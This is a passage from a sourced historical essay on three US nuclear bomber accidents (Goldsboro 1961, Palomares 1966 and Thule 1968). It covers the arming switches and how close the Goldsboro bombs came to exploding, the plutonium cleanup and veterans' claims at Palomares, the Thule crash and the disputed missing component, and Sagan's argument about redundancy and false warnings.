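Several published accounts wrongly identify Weapon 2 as the bomb that came closest to exploding. Weapon 2 could not have detonated, because its high-voltage battery was still dead. In June 2014 the National Security Archive published a Sandia analysis of the accident, and its editor at first took the analysis to mean that Weapon 2 had come closest. He corrected this two days later, after hearing from Schlosser, but Boing Boing's *New truths revealed about 1961* (2014) had already reprinted the original wording, which said that Weapon 2 could have detonated if the shock had not damaged its switch contacts.

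The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, still repeats the mistake, describing Weapon 2 as the bomb with one switch left. It also credits the removal of the safing pins with preventing Weapon 1 from detonating, when their removal allowed the sequence to start.

*Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen* explains that the Goldsboro bombs were most likely sealed-pit weapons, which had no removable capsule. Later releases confirm this. One summary of the accident describes the bombs as "without nuclear capsule", which wrongly suggests that their cores were missing.

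The switch that stopped Weapon 1 was inside the bomb. Sandia's part number for it was MC-772, and engineers have called it the arm/safe switch, the ready/safe switch and the pre-arming switch. The T-249, a control box in the navigator's compartment, could send it a 28-volt signal to arm. The T-380, or readiness switch, was an additional cockpit control for a second crew member. According to the National Security Archive, safety experts had wanted the T-380 because they thought the T-249 alone made it "too easy to arm a bomb".

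Only the MC-772 could block the current inside a bomb that was already falling, because the T-249 stayed with the aircraft. The Archive's accounts from 2014 and 2022 nevertheless both name the T-249 as the switch that prevented the explosion. The T-249 mattered in that nobody had used it to arm the bombs, but the evidence for the cockpit settings is indirect. Searchers found some pieces of the T-249 but could not tell how the crew had set it. Bickelman inferred from the state of the bombs that both cockpit controls had been at "safe", which agrees with what the survivors said.

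### What the engineers concluded

The Air Force announced at once that the bomber had carried two nuclear weapons and that both were safe. The local newspapers lost interest within days. Bickelman's report largely agreed with the Air Force. It found that the safety features of both bombs had behaved normally, and that Sandia's components had performed as expected in bombs that left an aircraft without being armed. The arm/safe switch, the main safety device, had stopped the sequence.

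In the same month, two other engineers, J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland, wrote the Sandia analysis that the Archive published. They agreed that the arm/safe switch had worked. They were worried about the safing pins, because the lanyards had pulled the pins out even though nobody had pulled the lanyards. They warned against relying on the pins in an accident of this kind and urged a rapid change to every bomb of this family on airborne alert.

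Parker Jones, who supervised Sandia's nuclear weapons safety department, reached a much harsher verdict in 1969. He was responding to a book by the physicist Ralph Lapp, which said the accident involved a single 24-megaton bomb. Jones corrected errors like these but agreed with Lapp about the danger. He wrote that one "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. Bateman, in *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"*, quotes Jones's conclusion that the Mark 39 Mod 2 "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne alert role". Bateman also repeats the 24-megaton figure, which is about six times too high.

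Jones distrusted the switch partly because he thought a short circuit during a mid-air break-up could plausibly put current on the arming line. He also knew that the switch had a poor record. According to Weaver, Jones cited several cases in which shorted wires or human error had left a weapon's switch armed during flight. Weaver adds that a crew member could arm a weapon by bumping the cockpit control, or by playing with it when bored.

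R. N. Brodie repeated the warning in a 1987 review of the weapons safety program, written for Sandia. He concluded that there would have been a nuclear detonation if the switch in Weapon 1 had moved to "arm" before the aircraft broke up. His review is less reliable on other details. In a passage that Wellerstein reproduces, Brodie writes that the break-up pulled the pin from only one bomb and that the high explosive of the other detonated on impact. Bickelman, who had examined the recovered parts and is the better source on both points, reported that both bombs had lost their pins and that neither had detonated.

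The most commonly cited number of failures for the switch comes from a film that Sandia made for its own staff. In Wellerstein's transcript, a Sandia engineer mentions "some 30-some incidents" of inadvertent operation and says it was fortunate that the Goldsboro bombs did not have the same fault. The engineer does not give the period, the weapon types or the total number of switches, so the remark shows that the fault recurred but cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. In one well-documented case in 1962, a loose nut armed four Mark 28 bombs.

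Robert McNamara, who had become secretary of defense three days before the crash, cited it at a meeting with State Department officials in January 1963 to argue that only the president should be allowed to order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the notes of the meeting, he described two crashes, one in North Carolina and one in Texas, in which only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. Schlosser identifies the Texas crash as the one at Dyess in 1958.

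McNamara's phrase fairly describes the short circuit that Jones later worried about, but Bickelman reported no sign that any wires had nearly touched at Goldsboro. The remark is therefore weak evidence of what happened inside the bomb, though it strongly suggests that the Pentagon's civilian head took the accident seriously.

### Counting the barriers

Jones counted four safety mechanisms on the Mark 39. Two were "not effective in the air" and a third failed in the accident, leaving only the arm/safe switch. Arms Control Wonk's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2013) simplifies this to three of four devices failing, although two of those three could not have protected a falling bomb. Hancock mentions official statements that five of six steps, or six of seven, had taken place. These totals depend on how finely one divides the sequence. The table above divides it into 13 steps, of which Weapon 1 completed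 eight.

Such counts also misleadingly suggest that Weapon 1 passed through separate barriers that each happened to fail. Once its pins and rods were out, the generator, batteries, timer, parachute and pressure switch worked as they would have in any drop from that height, whether deliberate or accidental.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single event defeats several protections that looked separate. Extra barriers multiply safety only if they fail independently. At Goldsboro, the break-up of one aircraft pulled the pins, released the bombs and started the arming sequence in both. A second timer or another pressure switch would have added almost no protection, because the same fall would have operated it too.

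The crew had to be able to remove the pins from inside a pressurized aircraft, so designers ran a lanyard through the airframe. The pins could then be relied on only while the airframe stayed in one piece. General Power had complained about the lanyards two years before the accident and proposed replacing them, mainly because he thought other arrangements would suit his operations better.

Both the arm/safe switch and the high-voltage safing switch on Weapon 1 were at "safe" when it landed. But current through the arm/safe switch would have closed the high-voltage switch automatically, so "one switch away" accurately describes Weapon 1. It does not describe Weapon 2, which also lacked high voltage.

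The phrase doesn't establish how likely the last switch was to fail, which depends on whether the bomber's break-up could have moved it too. The wire to the switch might be tens of feet long, and Brodie asked how anyone could argue that a stray 28 volts would never reach it in a severe accident. Tests at Sandia after 1968 gave more reason for concern. Weaver describes fires that brought wires on opposite sides of a warhead into contact, and switches that closed under mechanical impact or stray current.

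This argument has limits, because power from the aircraft could reach the switch only while the bomb was still connected, so a short circuit had to occur in the right place within a short time. An impact might also arm the switch. In Weapon 2, the shock of landing turned the indicator to "arm" but wrecked the contacts. Nobody can tell from one broken switch whether a weaker blow could have turned it and left it working.

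When Schlosser obtained the Jones memo and *The Guardian* published it in 2013, some people doubted there had been any danger, arguing that an implosion bomb is very hard to set off by accident. Wellerstein answered that this was irrelevant to Weapon 1, because its own firing system could have set it off as designed.

William Stevens described two views of the accident in the Sandia film. Some people could say that "the bomb worked exactly like designed", and others that "all but one switch operated, and that one switch prevented the nuclear detonation".

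There is a good case that the design worked. Engineers had included the arm/safe switch to prevent a nuclear explosion unless someone had ordered one. Nobody had, and the switch contacts in both bombs stayed open through the destruction of the aircraft. The timer and pressure switches were never meant to prevent an unordered explosion, so it is unfair to count them as failed safety devices. Arms Control Wonk attributes the absence of nuclear explosions to "divine intervention and plain dumb luck", which gives the designers too little credit in this case.

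But Jones was asking whether the bomb was safe enough to fly around the clock, and one crash cannot settle that. This type of switch was a poor choice for the only barrier between a crash and a full-scale explosion, because ordinary aircraft current could close it and it was sometimes closed without anyone noticing. The designers deserve credit for the switch, but it was luck that no stray current reached it and that it was not already armed at takeoff.

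### What changed after the accident

Sandia had designed a remedy before the crash. In January 1960 the authorities approved a modification called Alt 197, which replaced the MC-772 with a new arm/safe switch. When set to "safe", the new switch also kept the low-voltage battery from starting, so a falling bomb would have no internal power and would not need safing pins. Neither Goldsboro bomb had the new switch. After the accident, the military withdrew unmodified Mark 39 Mod 2 bombs from deployment until technicians had fitted it.

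In March 1961, weeks after Goldsboro, another B-52 crashed near Yuba City, California, carrying two Mark 39s with the new switch. Both switches were at "safe", but the low-voltage batteries in one bomb fired anyway. The Defense Atomic Support Agency, which managed nuclear weapons matters for the armed services, suspected that the impact had jolted the generator into producing a pulse and that a short circuit had carried the pulse around the switch. The bomb did not complete its arming sequence, but the crash had bypassed part of the new protection in much the way that Jones later feared.

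The Air Force also had the B-52G's wings strengthened. The plane carried fuel in tanks that formed part of the wing structure, and its wings were under about 60 percent more stress in flight than those of earlier models. Boeing began the modifications in 1964.

Airborne alert continued for another seven years. The Air Force had ended it and retired the Mark 39 by the time Jones judged the bomb inadequate for that role.

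Sandia's more lasting answer to common-cause failure was Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, a design approach its engineers developed after 1968. They enclosed the detonators and firing set in a barrier that keeps out stray electrical energy. Arming signals can pass through the barrier only at strong links, switches that respond to a distinctive signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. The steady 28 volts that could arm a Mark 39 would not operate a strong link, so the link would still block firing energy however many wires in the aircraft had crossed.

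## Palomares, 1966: plutonium on farmland

Five years after Goldsboro, a B-52 from the same base lost four hydrogen bombs over a Spanish farming village. None is known to have come close to a nuclear explosion, but two scattered plutonium that is still in the soil.

### The collision

Tankers had refueled American alert bombers over Spain every day since 1961. On the morning of 17 January 1966, a B-52G and a KC-135 tanker collided at 31,000 feet in the last stages of hooking up. According to *Palomares Summary Report* (Place, Cobb and Defferding, 1975), a history for the Defense Nuclear Agency, the bomber broke apart at high altitude. The tanker stayed fairly intact until it exploded about 1,600 feet above the ground. All four men on the tanker died, as did three of the seven on the bomber. Fishing boats rescued three of the four survivors.

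Burning wreckage fell on and around Palomares, a village of about 2,000 people who lived mainly by growing irrigated crops, especially tomatoes. The wreckage injured nobody on the ground. The villagers had often watched aircraft refuel overhead, but they had no say in the flights, which took place under military agreements that Franco's dictatorship had signed with the United States in 1953.

### What happened to the four bombs

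The bomber carried four Mark 28 bombs, each with a maximum yield of 1.45 megatons. The first came down under its parachute, and a local resident found it with little damage. The second and third hit the ground hard and their high explosive went off. The fourth fell into the Mediterranean.

Accounts differ on whether the high explosive detonated in two bombs or three. The National Security Archive gives three. Sancho Llerandi (2013), in *Remediation after the Palomares Accident*, gives two and identifies them as numbers 2 and 3. He ran the clean-up research at CIEMAT, the Spanish state laboratory that monitors the site. The Pentagon's 1981 summary also gives two, as does the European Commission's *Verification under the terms of Article 35 of the Euratom Treaty* (2019), a report by radiation inspectors.

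The correct number of detonations is two, because searchers recovered the other two bombs, the first and the fourth, whole. Three bombs fell on land, which may explain the mistake. The Archive's passage also credits divers with recovering the fourth bomb, which lay far deeper than any diver could go.

Neither detonation gave a nuclear yield, because the explosive was set off by the impact rather than by a firing signal, but the blasts scattered plutonium. Palomares was in effect two unplanned tests of one-point safety. Two successes can rule out only a gross defect, since a design that gave a nuclear yield in one such impact out of ten would still pass both tests 81 percent of the time.

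The search for the fourth bomb, at sea, took much longer than the search on land. President Johnson ordered the Pentagon to do everything possible to find the weapons. A fisherman, Paco Simó Orts, said from the start that he had seen one sink, and the Navy eventually found it where he had said it would be, according to *Sixty years of 'Broken Arrow'* (Saanders, 2026). The Navy searched a seabed cut by canyons, using ships, small submarines and an unmanned recovery vehicle. During the search, it closed parts of the fishing grounds used by the people whose boats had rescued the airmen. The Navy photographed the bomb wrapped in its parachute at 2,550 feet and raised it from about 2,850 feet on 7 April, 80 days after the crash.

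### The clean-up in numbers

American and Spanish officials used portable detector readings, in counts per minute, to decide how to treat each piece of land. Crews were to dig up soil that read above 60,000 and ship it to the United States. They were to water and plough land that read between 700 and 60,000, and only water land that read below 700. Where they could do neither, such as on steep hillsides, officials allowed readings of up to 10,000. The crews burned the least contaminated vegetation and shipped the rest.

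The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Spain to the Department of State* shows how the United States and Spain settled on ploughing. In a trial on 18 and 19 February, ploughing brought readings below what technicians from both countries considered a "reasonable level". The embassy also advised caution about confirming the arrangement in writing.

Most of the figures below come from Sancho Llerandi. The number of barrels comes from Physics Today's *US agrees to clean area in Spain contaminated by hydrogen bombs* (2015).

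| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Land inside the contamination boundary, February 1966 | 263 hectares |
| Land from which crews removed soil | 2.2 hectares |
| Soil removed | 832 cubic metres |
| Vegetation removed | 306 cubic metres |
| Barrels shipped | About 5,000 |
| Land watered and ploughed | 115 hectares |
| Land still affected, 2006–08 survey | About 41 hectares |
| Soil above Spain's limits, same survey | 49,771 cubic metres |
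| Plutonium in the affected zones, same survey | About 485 grams |

Workers buried the barrels at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear weapons plant in South Carolina. The soil in them came from less than one percent of the contaminated land, and its volume corresponds to a layer about four centimetres deep.

Ploughing mixed a thin, heavily contaminated surface into the cleaner soil below without removing any plutonium. This made the dust less dangerous but increased the volume of contaminated soil. Crews were allowed to plough land with up to about 88 becquerels per gram in its top centimetre (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). Spreading that contamination evenly through 15 centimetres would give about six becquerels per gram. Spain now restricts the use of land at five becquerels per gram and forbids all use at 25.

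Sancho Llerandi calls the 1966 cleanup "very effective" at removing the worst soil and diluting the rest. The plutonium chemist Ketterer (2026), in *Palomares*, calls it "slipshod". The cleanup reduced the immediate hazard but left far more soil to clean up later. The volume of soil that now exceeds Spain's limits is sixty times what crews removed, partly because those limits are stricter than the 1966 ones.

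Later development also disturbed the ground when farmers levelled land for intensive cultivation in the 1980s and builders dug two reservoirs nearby. A survey in 1996 found more plutonium in the worst zone than earlier estimates had suggested, and in December 2004 the government approved a plan that restricted land use. Ground radar then located two buried pits in the worst zone, containing about 2,900 cubic metres of contaminated soil. Another zone, in the hills of the Sierra Almagrera, has never been cleaned up. The European Commission reports that officials discovered it only after the original clean-up.

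### How much plutonium remains

The available figures do not establish Ketterer's claim that the large majority of the plutonium is still in the soil. The Day's *Bill would make veterans involved in 1966 nuclear cleanup eligible for benefits* puts the release at more than three billion micrograms (three kilograms). A majority would therefore be more than 1.5 kilograms, about three times what the Spanish survey found in the affected zones.

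Some of the missing plutonium is probably in ploughed fields, too dilute to exceed the limits. By Sancho Llerandi's conversion, the ploughed land held at most about 530 grams in 1966. That could be an underestimate, because the detectors counted alpha particles, which even a thin film of soil or water blocks. Accounting for all the plutonium would also require the amount in the barrels, which neither author gives.

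Ketterer's objection to the standard is stronger. He cites a limit of 0.096 becquerels per gram for a contaminated naval site in San Francisco, about a fiftieth of the level at which Spain begins to restrict land. The Spanish level corresponds to a dose of one millisievert a year, less than half the average dose from natural sources. Whether that extra dose is acceptable is partly a question of values, and the residents have reason to ask why the dose allowed for them should be higher than for Californians.

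CIEMAT has had a technical plan for finishing the cleanup since 2009. In some of the soil, most of the radioactivity is in fine grains that make up about a tenth of the mass, so CIEMAT proposed to sieve the soil and keep only the contaminated fraction as waste. Elsewhere the radioactive particles cling to larger grains, and workers would have to wash and scrub them off first. CIEMAT expected to reduce about 50,000 cubic metres of soil to 6,000 in three years, for €31 million at 2009 prices, excluding final disposal of the waste.

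### Monitoring the residents

Thirty-nine days after the crash, the American and Spanish nuclear agencies agreed to study the village together in a program that became known as Project Indalo. The Department of Energy's *Spain Program* describes annual medical examinations, including measurements of plutonium in the body, for about 150 people who lived in Palomares at the time of the accident.

Participation is voluntary. Residents travel in groups of ten to give urine samples over 24 hours, away from the contaminated area so that dust does not get into the samples. Laboratories then measure plutonium and americium, a metal that forms as plutonium decays. Other staff sample the air, crops, water, snails, honey and goat's milk. External radiation from the soil is negligible, according to the European Commission, so the main concern is plutonium that people inhale or swallow.

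This design can show whether a volunteer has absorbed plutonium, and a medical examination may catch an illness early. It is poorly suited to showing whether the accident caused cancer, because volunteers may differ from their neighbours, 150 people are too few to reveal a modest increase in a common disease, and the published descriptions mention no comparison group from an uncontaminated village. The early record is also weak because, according to VOA, Spanish scientists used outdated equipment to assess the contamination until the 1980s. VOA also reports that the effect on residents remains unclear.

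Ketterer says residents have "undoubtedly" had excessive exposure, but he gives no measured doses. The reassuring view has a similar weakness, because the absence of a demonstrated effect means little if nobody has run a study able to detect one. International reviewers praised CIEMAT's soil survey in 2009, but their review covered the contamination map, not the villagers' health.

Critics also dispute the purpose of the program. Herrera Plaza (2022), in *La experimentación humana con plutonio en España*, treats it as human experimentation. The 1966 agreement gives him some support, since it describes research into the "physiological and ecological behaviour" of plutonium in a rural area. Nobody exposed the villagers on purpose, and they received medical care. But they went on living on contaminated land while two governments studied the effects on them, and under the agreement neither agency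 could release unpublished reports without the other's consent. The Department of Energy has since left that decision to CIEMAT. CIEMAT says the examinations are partly meant to ease the population's anxiety through their "psychological effect", which is odd because the program is also supposed to find out whether that anxiety is justified.

### Official silence and a long negotiation

Spain asked the American government not to discuss the nuclear side of the accident, and silence was already the usual American policy. But reporters could see soldiers with radiation detectors and a fleet searching the sea. According to the National Security Archive, Air Force press officers ended up admitting that they had not yet found "the thing that is not a bomb". Place and colleagues date the approved Pentagon news release to 2 March, more than six weeks after the crash.

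Franco's government wanted to calm the public and protect tourism. La Marea describes the best-known result, a swim off Palomares by the minister Manuel Fraga and the American ambassador, Angier Biddle Duke, while the fourth bomb was still missing. The danger to the villagers was dust on land, so the swim was no evidence that they were safe. Ketterer argues that both governments came to tell the story of the bomb's recovery and left out the plutonium. He notes that a sign on the fence around one impact point still forbids entry but does not mention plutonium.

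Spain banned flights carrying nuclear weapons over its territory, but airborne alert continued on other routes until the crash at Thule two years later. In 1985 James Miller, a State Department historian, wrote a secret study of both accidents for officials who wanted lessons for the next one. Its foreword called American nuclear deployments overseas a "fact of life" and held that the damage to national security from another accident would depend largely on how well governments managed the emergency. The department at first withheld much of the study, including material on the clean-up and on negotiations over nuclear access to Spain, but released most of the withheld material after an appeal.

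No treaty clearly settled who would pay for the land. A clause in the accident procedures that Spain and the United States agreed in 1954 made the Americans responsible for removing a crashed aircraft and its equipment, but did not mention contaminated soil. In 2007 the US Department of Energy agreed to pay a lump sum towards the Spanish survey instead of sharing future costs. Spain has paid for all the monitoring since 2010.

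In October 2015, US Secretary of State John Kerry and his Spanish counterpart signed a statement of intent to clean up the area further and move the soil to a suitable site in the United States. It set no timetable and did not say who would pay. In 2019, European Commission inspectors found that all planning was on hold until the two countries concluded a binding agreement. The Diplomat in Spain's *Government formally asks US to remove contaminated soil from Palomares area* (2023) reports that Spain renewed its request in March 2023.

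The amount of soil to be removed is also in dispute. A lawyer for the campaign group Ecologistas en Acción told VOA that the Americans had offered to take 27,000 "square meters" of land and that campaigners wanted all 50,000 removed. The larger figure matches CIEMAT's estimate of 50,000 cubic metres of soil, so the lawyer or VOA probably confused volume with area.

The group went to court to force the Spanish government to act. In October 2026, Spain's National Court questioned whether it had jurisdiction, according to Actualidad Almanzora's *La Audiencia Nacional no sabe si es competente para ordenar al Gobierno* (2026). A month later, when the case had already lasted three years, the same local news site reported that a ruling was still a year away (*La Audiencia Nacional no decidirá si ordena al Gobierno descontaminar Palomares*, 2026).

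### The clean-up crews

About 1,600 American service members took part in the response. Many later sought disability payments for illnesses they blamed on plutonium, and the Department of Veterans Affairs refused them for decades. Veterans needed evidence of exposure to challenge a refusal, and the military held much of it. In 2017 a veterans' organization sued for the records, according to *Veterans sickened by plutonium* (Vietnam Veterans of America, 2017).

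Victor Skaar, a retired Air Force sergeant, led a separate challenge to how the department estimated doses. In December 2019 a federal veterans' court let him proceed on behalf of a class of veterans, the first time it had done so in a benefits appeal, according to The Diplomat in Spain's *Un tribunal de EEUU reconoce la radiación de militares tras el accidente* (2019).

The department now presumes that Palomares veterans were exposed to radiation, which removes one obstacle to their claims. But an advocate told Task & Purpose in 2026 that veterans' radiation claims took about 14 years on average and that the department denied more than 86 percent of them.

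On 3 December 2026, Actualidad Almanzora's *EE. UU. valora indemnizar con 150.000 dólares a 350 veteranos* (2026) reported that the United States was considering paying $150,000 each to 350 Palomares veterans. A bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Radiation Exposure Compensation Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), includes the same sum. Under the bill, claimants must have taken part in the response on site between January 1966 and March 1967 and later developed one of the listed cancers or other diseases. Sworn statements from other people could help fill gaps in the records.

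Payments to 350 people would total $52.5 million, not counting the medical expenses that the bill also covers. That is more than CIEMAT's 2009 estimate for treating the soil, and the payments would reach fewer than a quarter of those who served at Palomares. The bill does not cover residents who took no part in the response.

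## Thule, 1968: the crash of a bomber watching a warning radar

Airborne alert continued for two years after the Palomares accident. On 21 January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed on the sea ice near Thule Air Base in northwestern Greenland. Its crew had been assigned to circle the base and watch its early-warning radar. The Air Force stopped flying nuclear weapons on alert the day after the crash.

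### A fire in the cabin

The bomber carried seven men, including an extra pilot so that the others could rest. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Nuclear Safety* (1970), a magazine issue devoted to the accident, traces the trouble to the heating. The cabin was uncomfortably cold, so the relief copilot switched the air supply to an emergency setting and turned the temperature up to its maximum. Very hot air flowed in. He lowered the temperature when others complained, but then someone smelled burning rubber.

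The navigator found nothing when he first searched the lower compartment, but on a second search he moved a metal box and discovered the fire. According to Domeneghetti's *When America lost a nuclear bomb in Greenland*, foam cushions over a heating vent had caught fire. The pilot reported the fire by radio and asked to land at Thule. Smoke then filled the cabin, the electrical power failed, and he ordered everyone out. The bomber crashed seven and a half miles from the base, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the accident.

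Six of the seven men survived. Two landed on the base and reported the crash within ten minutes, according to *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026). Rescuers reached three more within two hours but took 21 hours to find the gunner, who had drifted six miles on an ice floe.

### Four broken bombs

The aircraft hit the ice with about 225,000 pounds of fuel aboard. *Plutonium Contamination at Thule* describes a burned area 500 feet wide and 2,100 feet long, and ice cracked for 100 yards around the point of impact. The temperature was −24°F, and the sun would not rise for another three weeks.

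The high explosive in all four bombs detonated and scattered their plutonium, but there was no nuclear yield. The fullest study of the bombs' fate is *The Marshal's Baton*, by the Danish historian Christensen (2009). He thinks the explosions were more violent than those at Palomares because these bombs hit the surface much faster. The heaviest fragments slid up to two and a half miles across the ice.

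Crews collected the wreckage and put contaminated snow into storage tanks for shipment to the United States. They had to finish before the ice broke up in spring, which could carry plutonium and fuel to the coast. American and Danish scientists concluded in February that the radioactivity endangered neither people nor wildlife, but agreed to remove most of it from the ice. The work was nearly complete when they met again in March. In their joint statement, which the U.S. Air Force reprinted, they called the removal of the snow a "housekeeping measure".

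### The missing component

In November 2008 the BBC reported that the United States had abandoned one of the four bombs under the ice. The Copenhagen Post considers the BBC's evidence compelling, citing a July 1968 American document with orders to keep the search for an "object or missing weapon part" from foreign governments. Denmark's foreign minister asked the Danish Institute for International Studies to examine the 348 released documents behind the BBC's report, and Christensen took on the work.

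He concluded that no whole bomb was missing. His best evidence is that searchers found the tritium containers from all four bombs near the point of impact. Each bomb had one of these small containers in its tail, holding tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the first stage of the explosion. One of them came from serial number 78252, the supposedly lost bomb, so that bomb had broken up like the others.

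The rumor grew partly out of how investigators identified the debris. They matched numbered pieces of the bombs' second stages to three of the bombs but none to the fourth. They also had many pieces without numbers. Christensen compares this to dropping four identical vases from an aircraft and recovering a heap of glass. Being able to assemble recognizable parts of only three vases would not prove that the fourth was intact.

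The amount of plutonium also raised suspicion. Officials said the accident had involved about six kilograms, but standard reference works implied at least six kilograms in each of the four bombs. The gap of 18 kilograms suggested either hidden contamination or an unexploded weapon. Christensen found that bombs of this period held only about two kilograms each, and he estimates a total of about 7.5 kilograms, which roughly matches estimates of how much the explosions released.

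In August 1968 a small submarine, the Star III, made eleven dives in the bay. Christensen argues that its crew was looking for the missing uranium core of one bomb's second stage, a rod or tube perhaps 50 centimetres long, which he calls the marshal's baton. The submarine picked up an object of about the right shape, but it was apparently not the core. The search was much smaller than the one for the intact bomb at Palomares.

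The gas containers rule out a complete bomb on the seabed. Christensen also claims that no complete second stage lies there, but this is less certain. The searchers recovered 94 percent of the weight of three second stages, or about 70 percent of the weight of four, so the missing weight is slightly more than that of one complete second stage. Christensen replies that nobody could have recovered nearly everything from three shattered bombs and nothing from the fourth. This is plausible, but he was working from censored documents and had no full list of the recovered parts.

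The July document fits Christensen's account better than the BBC's because it mentions a weapon part rather than a weapon. Christensen also shows that Danish officials agreed to the survey in meetings with the Americans, whereas the Copenhagen Post says that the Danish authorities knew nothing of the dives, which it places in April. The document does suggest, however, that Washington wanted to hide part of the survey's purpose.

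### Why the bomber was there

The radar at Thule was part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which watched for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. It could give the United States roughly fifteen minutes' warning. An attacker would have good reason to destroy it first, so if its signals stopped, headquarters would have to decide whether the Soviet Union had destroyed the station or a communications line had failed.

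The Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 within sight of the base so that, if contact with Thule was lost, officers could radio the crew and ask whether the base was still standing. *Hard Head* (1962), a University of Toronto archive record, gives the purpose of these flights as maintaining surveillance of the warning system at Thule, and notes that the exercise was later renamed "Butter Knife". The bomber that crashed was on a mission called Butterknife V, according to nuclear weapons researcher Hans Kristensen's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*, published by Nukestrat.

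The arrangement proved useful in November 1961, when the Strategic Air Command lost contact with both the air defense headquarters in Colorado and the Thule radar. The lines were supposedly independent, so a simultaneous failure looked like an attack, and the command put its bomber crews on alert. A B-52 near Thule confirmed that the base was unharmed. The lines had failed together because they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

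### How a backup could create a false warning

Engineers call spare equipment that can take over when something fails redundancy, and they usually add it to make a system safer. The political scientist Scott Sagan used the Thule flights to show that it can also create a new danger. His argument, in Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), runs roughly as follows:

1. Silence from the radar was ambiguous, so the military added other sources of information. These included the bomber and a set of sensors that would report the flash of a nuclear explosion at the base.
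2. The bomber came from the airborne alert force, so it carried hydrogen bombs.
3. It spent hours near the radar, so if it crashed, it would probably crash near the radar too.
4. A crash into the radar station would silence the station and the bomber together. Headquarters would lose its warning signal and the witness who was there to explain the loss.
5. If one of the bombs also gave a nuclear yield, the flash sensors would report a nuclear explosion at Thule.

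Officers would then have had two or three reports that seemed to confirm one another, although one burning aircraft had caused them all. This is the same kind of common-cause failure as at Goldsboro, but a crash at Thule could have corrupted the evidence commanders needed to tell an accident from a war.

Sagan found no sign that the Strategic Air Command had recognized this danger when it planned the flights. Civilian leaders had little chance to recognize it, because the command had not told them that one of the alert bombers was circling Thule. In a 1959 study for Sandia, Carlson had already made the general point that an accident could look like an attack. But the people who worried about accidental explosions worked on bombs, while those concerned with false warnings worked on radars and communications. The orbit over Thule involved both risks, and apparently nobody considered them together.

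### Which links were likely

A bomber was much less likely to disable the radar than to crash somewhere near Thule, as one did in 1968. If a falling bomber were equally likely to land anywhere within seven and a half miles of the base, it would have about one chance in 177 of hitting a target of one square mile. But a crippled aircraft does not fall at random. The pilot was trying to reach the runway, and two of his crew came down on the base, so the empty bomber must have passed close to it.

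A nuclear yield was unlikely too. The four bombs at Thule and the two whose conventional explosives detonated at Palomares were all Mark 28s, and none of the six produced a nuclear yield. But six such results, like the two from Palomares alone, can rule out only a gross defect. There were also reasons to distrust the Mark 28. A loose nut had armed four of them on the ground in 1962, and the National Security Archive reports that in the mid-1970s Sandia listed the Mark 28 among four weapons that needed urgent attention because of the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation.

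The next step in the argument is that headquarters would have had no innocent explanation. On 21 January it had some basis for one, because the pilot had reported the fire by radio before he lost power. A bomber that broke up without warning, as at Palomares, would not have sent that message. The two airmen who raised the alarm within ten minutes could do so only because the base had survived, and ten minutes is a large part of a fifteen-minute warning.

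The last link, from a mistaken report to a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, is the most speculative. Officers would have looked for missiles on other radars and found none. They could have sent up bombers, which can be recalled, unlike missiles. They would also have considered whether a Soviet attack made sense that day. Podvig (2025), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, judges that an accidental nuclear detonation would probably not lead to escalation in most cases. Thule was a worse place for one than most, because a surprise attack might begin with a single explosion at the warning radar. A silent radar would also have been harder to dismiss two days later, after North Korea had seized the American intelligence ship *Pueblo*.

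A defender of the flights could add that communications fail far more often than bombers crash into radar stations. The flights guarded against a common cause of false alarms and introduced a rare one, so they may have reduced the total danger. The November 1961 incident is evidence for this view, while the full sequence of events that Sagan described never occurred.

But this only justifies having an aircraft watch Thule, and that aircraft did not need to carry hydrogen bombs. The bombs were aboard because the Joint Chiefs of Staff held that part of the bomber force "must be kept on continual alert status fully armed", and it was convenient to have one of those bombers also watch the radar. According to Nukestrat, by December 1969 the Air Force was flying a mission called Thule Monitor without nuclear weapons and outside Greenland's airspace. The new arrangement kept much of the benefit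 and removed most of the danger that Sagan describes. Planners could have adopted it years earlier if they had seen the problem.

### Why it took a second accident

The Department of Defense gives three reasons for ending airborne alert in 1968: the accidents, above all Palomares and Thule; the rising cost of the flights; and the arrival of long-range missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly. The cost and the missiles were already reasons to end the flights in 1966, when Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, proposed doing so. The Joint Chiefs and the Strategic Air Command objected, and the two sides agreed to cut the flights from twelve bombers a day to four, one of which went to Thule.

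The crash must have forced the Strategic Air Command's decision to take the weapons off its alert aircraft the next day, since cost and missiles explain why the United States could stop but not why it stopped then. After Palomares, the military had been able to treat the problem as a Spanish one and use other routes. A second crash on an ally's territory two years later made that harder, and by then the program was small enough to give up without much loss.

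The crash also caused a political crisis in Denmark, which governed Greenland and did not allow nuclear weapons there. The crash came less than 48 hours before a Danish election. The foreign minister and the prime minister announced that no American aircraft carried nuclear weapons over Greenland. The American embassy urged Washington to stress that an emergency had "diverted" the bomber to Thule, although it had been circling there as planned. According to the U.S. State Department, four months of negotiations ended in a new agreement between the two countries.

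The cover story lasted until the 1990s, when declassified American documents revealed the flights. Nukestrat's *Denmark's Thulegate* describes the scandal that followed. A Danish government report in 1995 found that Prime Minister H. C. Hansen had tacitly given the Americans permission in 1957, by not mentioning Denmark's policy when their ambassador asked about deploying nuclear weapons in Greenland. Shortly after the report, the foreign minister told the press that no nuclear weapons had ever been on the ground there, but a few days later the United States told him that they had.

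### Safer flights or no flights

The expected number of accidents is the number of flights multiplied by the chance of an accident on each flight. Engineers mostly work on reducing the chance per flight. After Goldsboro they fitted a better arming switch to the Mark 39 and strengthened the B-52's wings. Such measures address known causes, but Goldsboro began with a fuel leak, Palomares with a collision during refueling, and Thule with a fire in cushions over a heating vent, so fixing the cause of one accident would not have prevented the next.

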